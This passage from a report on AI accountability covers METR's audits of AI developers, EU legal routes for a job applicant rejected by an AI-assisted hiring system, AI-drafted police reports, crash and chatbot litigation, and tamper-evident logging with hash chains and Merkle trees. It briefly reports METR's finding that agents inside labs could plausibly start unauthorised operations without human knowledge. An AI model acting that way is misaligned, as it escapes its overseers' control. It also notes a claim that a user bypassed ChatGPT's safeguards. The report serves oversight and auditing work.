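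Airlines and manufacturers help the NTSB gather the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but they take no part in the board's analysis of the cause. US law prohibits the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, and it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts instead. Reasoning traces could get similar treatment. NTSB investigations differ from the OpenAI investigation in that the law and the board, rather than the airline, decide what the public can read.

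Companies could object that such a body would expose their secrets or subject them to several investigations at once. To address these concerns, Arnold and Llerena propose that an investigation open only after defined triggers and stay limited to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency could take priority over the others.

One argument for voluntary access is speed. The three investigators arrived less than three weeks after the attack and published within seven weeks of it, whereas NTSB investigations often take a year or more. METR also called OpenAI's cooperation an "excellent precedent" and found its staff forthcoming. But a government investigator could publish interim findings, as the NTSB does. The strongest part of the proposal, the duty to preserve records, also takes effect immediately.

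Public authorities already have some power to demand evidence. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face breach by the Federal Trade Commission, several state attorneys general and a Senate subcommittee. Solender and Curi (2026) had reported the Senate investigation in September, in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*. Arnold and Llerena argue that no agency has both the mandate and the technical expertise to establish what happened.

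Nguyen and colleagues argue that an investigation of model behaviour can help a company's defence if it neglects the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. Better access to transcripts would not solve this problem, because the evidence for those is in emails, risk assessments and minutes of meetings. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI left such matters out of scope, so a subpoena may be the only way for outsiders to get those documents.

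In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms fall well short of this. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is one of the publishers suing OpenAI. Apollo's four months is still a large improvement on six days, but Apollo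 can tell readers that OpenAI withheld something important only if its contract allows this.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had negotiated better publishing terms a few months before the Hugging Face incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning traces, and answered questions about how the company used and monitored them.

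METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report itself. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication but did not need their approval. A company could therefore remove a confidential number but couldn't stop METR from concluding that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations.

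The companies could also avoid an unwelcome result by withdrawing. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Suppose ten companies let auditors in and four have a serious fault. If those four withdraw silently, the public will read only about the six sound companies. METR's four participants include most of the best-known developers, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

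METR also acknowledges that it marked redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that it left out some interesting supporting details without noting the omission. It says it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It describes the exercise as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability.

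### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also checked documents that Anthropic wrote about its own models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed five redactions by their scope, justification, balance and materiality (whether the missing text matters to the argument). California's SB 53 requires companies to justify their redactions but does not set up a routine check against the originals. METR's voluntary reviews do part of this checking.

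In May 2026, METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. One weakness was a staff survey with too few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions. Anthropic had given METR the list of survey questions (METR, 2026), so METR could criticise the survey itself as well as the published result.

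METR had its most extensive access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the evidence, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

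METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had removed a great deal and that this would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify.

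Safety and commercial interest are both plausible reasons for the redactions, but they are hard to separate because a method that would speed up a rival is dangerous as well as commercially valuable. Only someone who has read the redacted passages can judge whether Anthropic removed more than safety required.

| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | OpenAI investigation (August) | Anthropic assessment (November) |
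|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Four-week assessment window | Six days on the premises | About 11 weeks |
| Main evidence | Internal models; companies' answers | 1,300 transcripts; message board; nine researchers | Internal data; about 15 interviews |
| Company's control over publication | Could remove its own non-public facts or leave silently; no approval of the report | Could remove non-public information | Could remove non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions |
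| Redaction statement | No important redactions without a note | No important redactions without a note | Company redacted most of the most informative evidence |

### When an auditor knows more than it can publish

METR's November redaction statement was much less reassuring than its earlier ones. METR acknowledges that its report doesn't make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also added a table showing which key evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

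Because METR printed a damaging version of its usual first-page sentence when it applied, its other statements are more credible, including the reassuring version on the OpenAI investigation. Readers would learn little from the sentence if it were equally reassuring in every report.

A reader who saw all the evidence might become more confident in METR's estimate, or might settle on a different one. In its statement, METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and says that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. This uncertainty weakens the support that the statement gives to thezvi's reading, which is that the published arguments are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic allowed it to make, and that the full case is stronger.

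Readers can also consider whether a company would have wanted to hide the published conclusion. On the same day, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had little to gain from that criticism, so its publication is some evidence of METR's independence. The finding that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast is more ambiguous because it may worry regulators but please investors, and the company was about to sell shares.

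The terms of an audit matter most when readers can't see the evidence. An auditor should be able to write the search or draw the sample, and should publish how it did so. OpenAI chose the searches in the Hugging Face case, but METR published the search term for the larger set, so readers can tell that the search would miss agents that never used the main board. The auditor and the company also have to settle the right to publish conclusions before the auditor sees any evidence. Otherwise a favourable report may only mean that the company had no reason to block it. The auditor, rather than the company, should write the redaction statement, which should list the kinds of material removed, the conclusions that depend on each kind, and any records the company refused to supply.

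Someone other than METR could check the parts of its report that are redacted for the public. thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report from Anthropic. A government laboratory or another auditor, bound to confidentiality, could also read the unredacted version and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Any disagreement would give the public information that METR's statement alone can't provide.

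Stricter terms might mean fewer audits, because any company that can refuse an auditor can also refuse the terms. METR let companies withdraw quietly, partly to preserve its working relationships with them, and the recruitment vendor could hire an auditor who asks for less. A customer with thousands of job applicants has some power to prevent this, because it could refuse to buy the vendor's software without an audit on stricter terms.

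## Can a person harmed by an AI decision get the record and have the decision corrected?

A rejected job applicant has legal rights in the EU that an outside auditor lacks, but doesn't have an employer's power to refuse to buy the vendor's software. To have the rejection corrected, the applicant must learn that the employer used AI, obtain the data and an explanation, show an error, and get a new decision. The law helps a good deal with the early steps but much less with getting a new decision.

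In the example, the employer rejects the applicant on 15 May 2028, after the agent sends the scoring tool a 2 instead of a 12. The applicant starts asking questions on 1 September.

| Step | Record the applicant needs | If the holder deleted it | If the holder redacted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that the employer used AI | The employer's notice to applicants | The applicant may not know there is anything to ask about | Without the vendor's name, the applicant can ask only the employer |
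| Obtain the data | The application, the tool call, the score | The employer can only confirm that nothing remains | A mask over the number 2 hides the mistake |
| Obtain an explanation | The scoring formula and hiring criteria as they stood in May | The employer can describe only its current system | An authority or court can read the original |
| Show an error | The application and the tool call, side by side | The applicant has only their own copy of the application | Masked names do no harm; masked numbers do |
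| Get a new decision | The corrected data and the manager's reasons | Someone has to start again from a fresh application | The new decision-maker needs the full version |

### From the rejection letter to the data

A rejection letter might not mention that software was used. From 2 December 2027, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require employers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This duty applies even if a manager approves the decision. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. But Article 26(11) doesn't require the employer to name the system's vendor.

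The applicant can get the name under Article 15 of the GDPR, which already applies. It entitles people to a copy of their personal data and to know where it came from, who received it and how long the holder plans to keep it. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that anyone who asks should normally get the recipients' names, rather than a category such as "IT suppliers". The applicant needs to write only to the employer, because a vendor that processes applications on an employer's behalf must help the employer answer the request.

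The CJEU has also ruled that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully. A copy of the tool call would show the number 2, which a letter confirming that the employer processed "application data" would not. The employer can mask information about other people. The CJEU held in a Finnish case about a bank's access logs that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, but normally not who they were. By the same reasoning, the applicant could expect to see that someone approved the rejection at 11:32, perhaps with the manager's name masked.

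The employer has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. A request made on 1 September could therefore go unanswered until 1 December, about two weeks after the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period ends and the vendor may delete the logs of the run. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. An applicant who invokes it in the first letter gets something close to a preservation order without going to court, though few applicants are likely to know this.

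The access right may become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might use this ground to refuse a request from an applicant who is collecting evidence of discrimination. The European Parliament was still considering the proposal in August 2026, according to Kowalski.

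### Two rights to an explanation

Article 15 also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that Article 22 covers. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The employer will argue that Article 22 doesn't apply here because the manager made the decision.

The applicant can respond that the score was itself an automated decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score can be one if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The applicant can also argue that the manager's review was a formality, which the approval log may show, for example if it contains 40 approvals in four minutes. But Article 15 gives the applicant only their own entry, so a court or data-protection authority would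 have to obtain the other 39.

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this argument because it also covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. It entitles the person affected to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* emphasises that this duty falls on the deployer, not the company that built the model. The employer must therefore explain software it did not write, and would probably need the vendor's log to do so.

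Article 86 has the same start-date problem as incident reporting. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the 2026 amendment kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 for the article but postponed the definition of a high-risk system, on which the right depends. A job applicant can therefore probably rely on Article 86 only from 2 December 2027, and perhaps not at all if the vendor's system was already on the market by then.

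An applicant who gets no explanation under Article 86 can complain to a market surveillance authority. In summer 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found only eight EU countries on the Commission's list of contact points for these authorities, three of them provisionally. Every EU country already has a data-protection authority, so a complaint under the GDPR is easier to make.

### What an explanation must contain

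In the leading case on explanations, an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, because it neither explained the logic of the assessment nor gave adequate reasons for being unable to. CK therefore already had a court order for an explanation. The dispute that went to the CJEU was about enforcing that order, according to *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025).

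The CJEU ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision. A complex formula or an account of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how different data would have changed the result.

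Suppose the scoring tool's formula for candidates with the applicant's qualifications is 35 + 3 × years of experience. If the employer tells the applicant that the logged score of 41 was based on two years' experience and that twelve years would have given 71, the applicant will see the mistake at once. A statement that the tool "considers qualifications and experience" would be true but would not reveal the mistake. An employer with only event records could not give the more specific explanation.

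### Weighing a secret the applicant can't see

The tool's operator may object that its formula is a trade secret, but under C-203/22 it can't settle that question itself. The company responsible must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see, as the legal news service Mondaq explains. The ruling also undermined an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, according to datenschutz notizen.

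The ruling leaves much of the procedure open, including when a company has to consult the authority. In the example, an official could obtain the formula and the source log, enter 2, and check that the formula produces 41. Many formulas would give 41 for this applicant, so one match is weak evidence. The official should also test the formula on other applicants' logged values, and could then enter 12 to learn what the score should have been. Testing the formula matters because a company could describe a tidier one than it used. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists the accuracy of the information provided among the issues in the case.

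Deciding what to tell the applicant is harder. An applicant who is told the scores of 41 and 71 can work out that each year of experience is worth three points, if every year counts equally. Applicants who compared their explanations could work out much of the rest of the formula. If the operator has a strong case for secrecy, the official could say only that the corrected score would have been higher than the lowest score among the people the employer interviewed.

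That would show the applicant that the mistake mattered, but the applicant could not argue that three points a year is too few. An official who hears only the company's account might not think of that argument either. A court can reduce this unfairness by letting the applicant's lawyer or an independent expert read the formula under a duty of confidentiality. EU law uses a similar arrangement in lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, where the lawyers and at least one person from each side must have access.

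### Showing the error and getting a new decision

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the CJEU said that a candidate can't use this right to change wrong answers, but could use it if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts. The 2 in the tool call resembles a mixed-up script, because it describes a career that isn't the applicant's. The score of 41 is harder to classify, because the tool calculated it correctly from the wrong number.

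Correcting the number doesn't oblige the employer to decide again, and Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer to requiring one. When it permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. By September, though, the employer has probably filled the post. German equality law, for example, gives a victim of discrimination compensation but no right to the job.

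If the record is complete and accurate, the applicant may also have nothing to correct. An applicant who objects to a hiring criterion that the agent applied correctly would have to challenge the criterion under equality law. Such a challenge usually requires evidence about other applicants, which Article 15 doesn't provide.

In a 2012 equality-law case, the CJEU held that Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a job, had no right to see the file on the person hired. But it also held that a court could treat the company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. Under data-protection law, by contrast, an employer is usually not liable for failing to produce a record that it lawfully deleted before the request arrived.

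### Police reports drafted by AI

A person who disputes a police report faces a different problem when software wrote the first version. Draft One, made by the American body-camera company Axon, uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement and copies the text into the department's records.

The digital-rights organisation EFF reported in July 2025 that Axon's report-writing software, Draft One, kept neither the first draft nor later versions. If a report stated that someone had made a threatening gesture, nobody could check afterwards whether the officer or the software had written that statement. An Axon product manager had told police that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the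 reports officers had written with Draft One. When another department struggled to find its reports, an Axon representative exported the list from the company's internal data.

Axon replied in a statement to Ars Technica (*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report. It said Draft One mirrors long-standing practice, in which police save only the final report. EFF answers that an officer using a word processor is the only author, whereas a Draft One report has two authors, the officer and the AI.

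A defendant can often show that a police report is false by comparing it with the recording, whether an officer or an AI wrote the report. But the recording can't show whether the officer lied or signed the report without noticing the AI's mistake, and a department would need to know that before disciplining the officer or fixing the software.

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires police to state on a report that they used AI, and to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association supported the bill because police narratives, including their errors, often "become the default truth", according to a press release from the California State Senate.

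Axon then changed its product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting that keeps the original draft. It also describes a report of all Draft One use in a department, which EFF had been unable to find a year earlier. By default, Draft One refuses to draft reports about felonies or arrests, and the audit trail shows if an officer changed those details after a refusal and tried again.

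The guide also describes several ways to lose the draft:

- The setting that keeps drafts is off until an administrator turns it on.
- A department can link drafts to its footage, so that Axon's system deletes a draft along with the last recording behind it, even if the report remains.
- If staff redact a report's narrative while partly sealing a case, the system deletes the whole original draft. Axon advises departments to download it first.

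In the last case, redaction destroys the source log. A California department that forgot to download the draft would probably break SB 524.

Even a department that follows the law may be unable to show where a sentence in a report came from. Officers can type or dictate notes before Draft One writes the draft. The audit trail records that an officer added notes, but Axon's system doesn't store their text, and SB 524 doesn't require it to. If the draft mentions a gesture that nobody described on the recording, the record may not show whether the officer put it in the notes or the model invented it.

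SB 524 also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer might struggle to present a difference between the draft and the report as a contradiction by the officer. The law doesn't entitle a defendant to a copy of the draft, so the lawyer would have to obtain it through the usual disclosure rules. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, avoids these disputes by refusing AI-assisted police narratives, according to a later EFF review.

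### Benavides v. Tesla

In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the victims' lawyers recovered a record that Tesla said it did not have. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

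After a crash, a Tesla sends the company a "collision snapshot" of its data. In one lawsuit over a crash, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the snapshot. Their lawyers had recovered the car's Autopilot computer, so they gave a copy of its contents to a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialises in data from damaged Teslas. He found the key data within minutes, according to the Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025). The car had marked the data for deletion, but he also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, according to the Post, as quoted by Pixel Envy.

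Tesla denies hiding anything. In a Post article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, its lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" with the data but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla had no reason to conceal the data, because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so how much the snapshot influenced them is unknown. The same seconds of data could show a driver who wasn't looking and a system that failed to stop the car, so the snapshot supported both sides' arguments and the jury still had to decide how to divide the blame.

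Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August.

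The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because the wrecked car held a second copy of the data. A job applicant has no such copy, and the nearest equivalent is the model provider's record of the three requests, which the provider keeps only briefly.

### Families and the chats of people who have died

A family that still has the dead person's phone may be able to get the record without the company's help. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, and without it they might never have known there was anything to investigate. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicide.

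OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer, it argued that the complaint quoted selected passages that needed more context, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal because of their sensitivity, so the public can't check either account against the full text. Both parties have the conversations but disagree about what they show. The transcripts also don't record what OpenAI's classifiers flagged or whether anyone at the company saw it, which matters to its liability. The family has to obtain those records through the court.

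Families without a copy of the chats are in a weaker position. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI in December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. According to the complaint, OpenAI declined to give the estate his full chat history. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filing. Some of the conversations are public only because Soelberg had posted videos of them, and those don't show him discussing a plan to kill her. The undisclosed chats could strengthen or weaken the estate's case.

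A dead user's heirs also face obstacles. Most US states have adopted a model law under which an executor can obtain the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if the person consented, for instance in a will, or a court orders it. A teenager is unlikely to have left a will. The executor can get other digital files unless the person prohibited it, and it is debatable whether a chatbot conversation is a "communication" under these laws. In the EU, the GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so parents can't use Article 15 on behalf of a dead child.

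German inheritance law gives families more access. The parents of a girl killed by a Berlin underground train wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had killed herself. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that they had inherited her contract with Facebook, and with it the right to see her account. Facebook then sent them a memory stick containing a single document of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court ruled that Facebook had to let them move around the account as their daughter had. German heirs could probably make the same argument about a ChatGPT account, but they would get only the chats the user had not deleted.

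## How can anyone tell that a log is complete and true?

Families and job applicants usually get a record from the organisation they are in dispute with, so they have to decide whether to believe it. A log can be misleading in four ways, and cryptography helps with only two of them.

| What went wrong | In the recruitment example | Can cryptography reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software never logged an event | The agent ran the scoring tool twice, and the log contains only the second score | No |
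| An entry was false from the start | The log shows that the manager opened the application, but the manager never did | No |
| Somebody changed an entry later | The vendor changes the 2 in the tool call to a 12 | Yes, if an outsider holds a fingerprint of the log from before the change |
| Somebody deleted an entry | The vendor removes the tool call | Yes, on the same condition, but it can't restore the content |

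A log that lets people detect later changes is tamper-evident. The vendor can still alter it, but will have trouble hiding the alteration.

### A chain of three entries

The fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length number that a hash function calculates from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small edit gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to the researchers Haber and Stornetta, who used it to prove when a document existed.

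In a toy version, the software starts with a hash of 100. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Years of experience in the application | 12 | 100 × 37 + 12 = 3,712 | 712 |
| 2. Years the agent sent to the scoring tool | 2 | 712 × 37 + 2 = 26,346 | 346 |
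| 3. Score | 41 | 346 × 37 + 41 = 12,843 | 843 |

Now the vendor changes the 2 to a 12 to hide the agent's mistake. An auditor who repeats the calculation for the second entry gets 26,356, so the hash should be 356, but the log still contains 346. If the vendor replaces 346 with 356, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because 356 × 37 + 41 is 13,213, which gives 213 instead of 843. To hide the edit, the vendor has to replace the second entry's hash and every hash after it.

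Three digits are too few for real use, because the vendor could write 1,002 years instead of 2 and get the same hash. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, a function whose hashes have 256 binary digits, and nobody has published two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. If a software update stores a score as 41.0 instead of 41, the hash changes even though the meaning stays the same. The auditor would need an older copy of the log to find out what the entry used to contain.

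### Why an outsider needs the latest hash

A vendor that controls the whole log can replace all the later hashes as well. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured one logging program at about 44,600 entries a second on a single processor core. At that speed, the vendor could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 22 seconds. The rebuilt log in the example would end in 213, and every calculation in it would be correct. The auditor can detect the edit only by knowing that the log once ended in 843.

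The vendor therefore has to leave its latest hash with someone it doesn't control. In 1995, Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing its hash in *The New York Times* every week. To rewrite Surety's old records without being noticed, someone would also have had to change the back issues of the newspaper held in libraries.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much an outside hash helps. They tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 agent actions at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the last entry because no later hash depended on it. The chain also missed every fork, where someone keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people. The vendor could show the employer a log with a 2 and the authority a log with a 12, and both would pass the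 check. Comparing the logs with hashes published elsewhere revealed every fork.

The vendor can still secretly change anything it has logged since it last lodged a hash. If it lodges one every hour, its chance to secretly alter the 09:14 tool call ends at 10:00, before the manager approves the rejection. If it lodges one a month, it may still have time to alter the record after an early complaint.

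The employer could hold the hashes, but it may share the vendor's interest in hiding discrimination. A regulator or a commercial timestamping service would be more neutral. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their hashes on a blockchain, a public database that many computers copy, so that people who never agreed on a trusted third party can check them. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions, with one hash for every 100 actions. But they accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides choose it in advance, as the employer and vendor could do in their contract.

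### Proving one entry in a million

With a simple hash chain, the vendor can't prove that one entry is genuine without supplying data about every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The vendor gives the outsider the root to keep.

Suppose the log has eight entries and an auditor wants to check the third. The vendor supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the lodged root, the entry was in the log when the vendor lodged the root.

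The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size, so about 20 hashes are enough for a log of one million entries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the whole proof is 640 bytes, and it contains no text from other applicants' entries.

Web browsers already rely on this method. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees at internet scale. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for AI agents, explains that these trees also allow consistency proofs. Such a proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

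A valid proof for one entry doesn't show that the vendor has handed over all the relevant entries. The vendor could supply valid proofs for 150 flattering runs and withhold the rest. An auditor can prevent this by asking for the hashes of all one million entries, about 32 megabytes, and checking that they produce the root. The auditor then knows how many entries there are and can choose at random which ones to read. Such a list would also help investigators like METR's, who had to rely on OpenAI's staff to extract transcripts.

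### Removing a name and proving the rest

A redacted copy normally fails a hash check, because blacking out the name changes the text. To prevent this, the vendor can hash each field separately when it writes the entry, then calculate the entry's hash from the field hashes. In a redacted copy, the vendor supplies the time, the 2 and the 41 in full, but only the hash of the applicant's name. The auditor hashes the visible fields, calculates the entry's hash from those hashes and the one supplied for the name, and checks that it matches the entry's hash in the tree.

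An ordinary hash would not hide the name, though. An auditor with a list of 300 applicants could hash each name and see which one matched. Years of experience would be even easier to guess, since there are only about 50 plausible values.

The vendor therefore adds a salt, a long random number, to each field before hashing it, and reveals the salt only if it reveals the field. With a salt of 128 binary digits, someone testing a single name would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. Each field needs its own salt, because if the whole entry shared one, the auditor would receive it with the score and could start guessing names again. Mobile driving licences that follow the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 use the same method, so that a bar can check a customer's age without seeing their address.

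Salted fields also limit what a company can hide. If the entry's hash covers the field labels, the company can't later mask the 2 and claim it was a name. In an ordinary redacted copy, an auditor has to trust the company about what each mask covers.

The method works less well for free text, where a name may appear in the middle of a sentence. The vendor could hash every word separately, but a 32-byte hash and a 16-byte salt for each word of a 500-word application would take up 24,000 bytes, several times the size of the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system instead encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor can open three events out of a thousand but will see everything in those three, including any names.

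### Does destroying the salt erase the name?

A vendor can erase personal data from a log without making it possible to change the log secretly. If the log uses salted hashes, the vendor can destroy a name and its salt but keep the hash. The rest of the log still passes every check, and without the salt nobody can test guesses at the name against the hash.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling which tools agents may use, applies a similar idea to encrypted records. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. The paper concludes that data can be erased without breaking the audit history. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious about destroying keys. They don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still identify someone.

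The cautious position is easier to defend, because an entry without a name may still contain an application number, an employer and the time 09:14, which together could identify the applicant. The vendor must also destroy every copy of the name and salt, including those in backups. If its software derives all the salts from one master secret, anyone with that secret can recalculate a deleted salt, a problem that independent random salts avoid.

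France's data-protection authority, CNIL, considered a similar method in its 2018 guidance on blockchains. It accepted that destroying the secret brings the result closer to erasure, but did not treat this as equivalent to erasure. A vendor that uses long random salts, destroys all the copies and removes other identifying details has a good argument that it has complied. If the applicant has already brought a claim, the vendor may not have to erase the record, since the GDPR makes an exception for data necessary for legal claims.

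### The Audit Trails design and prototype

Ojewale and colleagues, whose January 2026 paper proposed common fields for logs, also built a small open-source prototype. Their design has three layers:

- **Capture** collects the entries. Small programs called emitters report events from the software that trains, releases and runs a model. People add approvals, exceptions to the usual rules and formal assurances.
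- **Store** links the entries in a hash chain. Organisations can also sign their entries.
- **Use** lets auditors check the chain, reconstruct the history of a model version and export part of the log. It can log these exports too, so there is a record of who inspected what.

Companies that don't want to share their logs can exchange signed references. A reference identifies an entry in another company's log and includes a few harmless details, such as a model version and a hash. For example, a recruitment vendor could log a reference to its model provider's release record without seeing the rest of the provider's log.

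The prototype is a Python library that writes to an ordinary text file. A few extra lines in a training script make the library log the start and end of training, each pass through the data, and the test results. When the model is in use, the library logs how long each request took, along with hashes of the request and the response. An investigator who obtained the exact text of a request from the model provider could therefore check it against the vendor's log. A separate command adds people's approvals to the same file. A verification program repeats the chain's calculations and reports the first mismatch.

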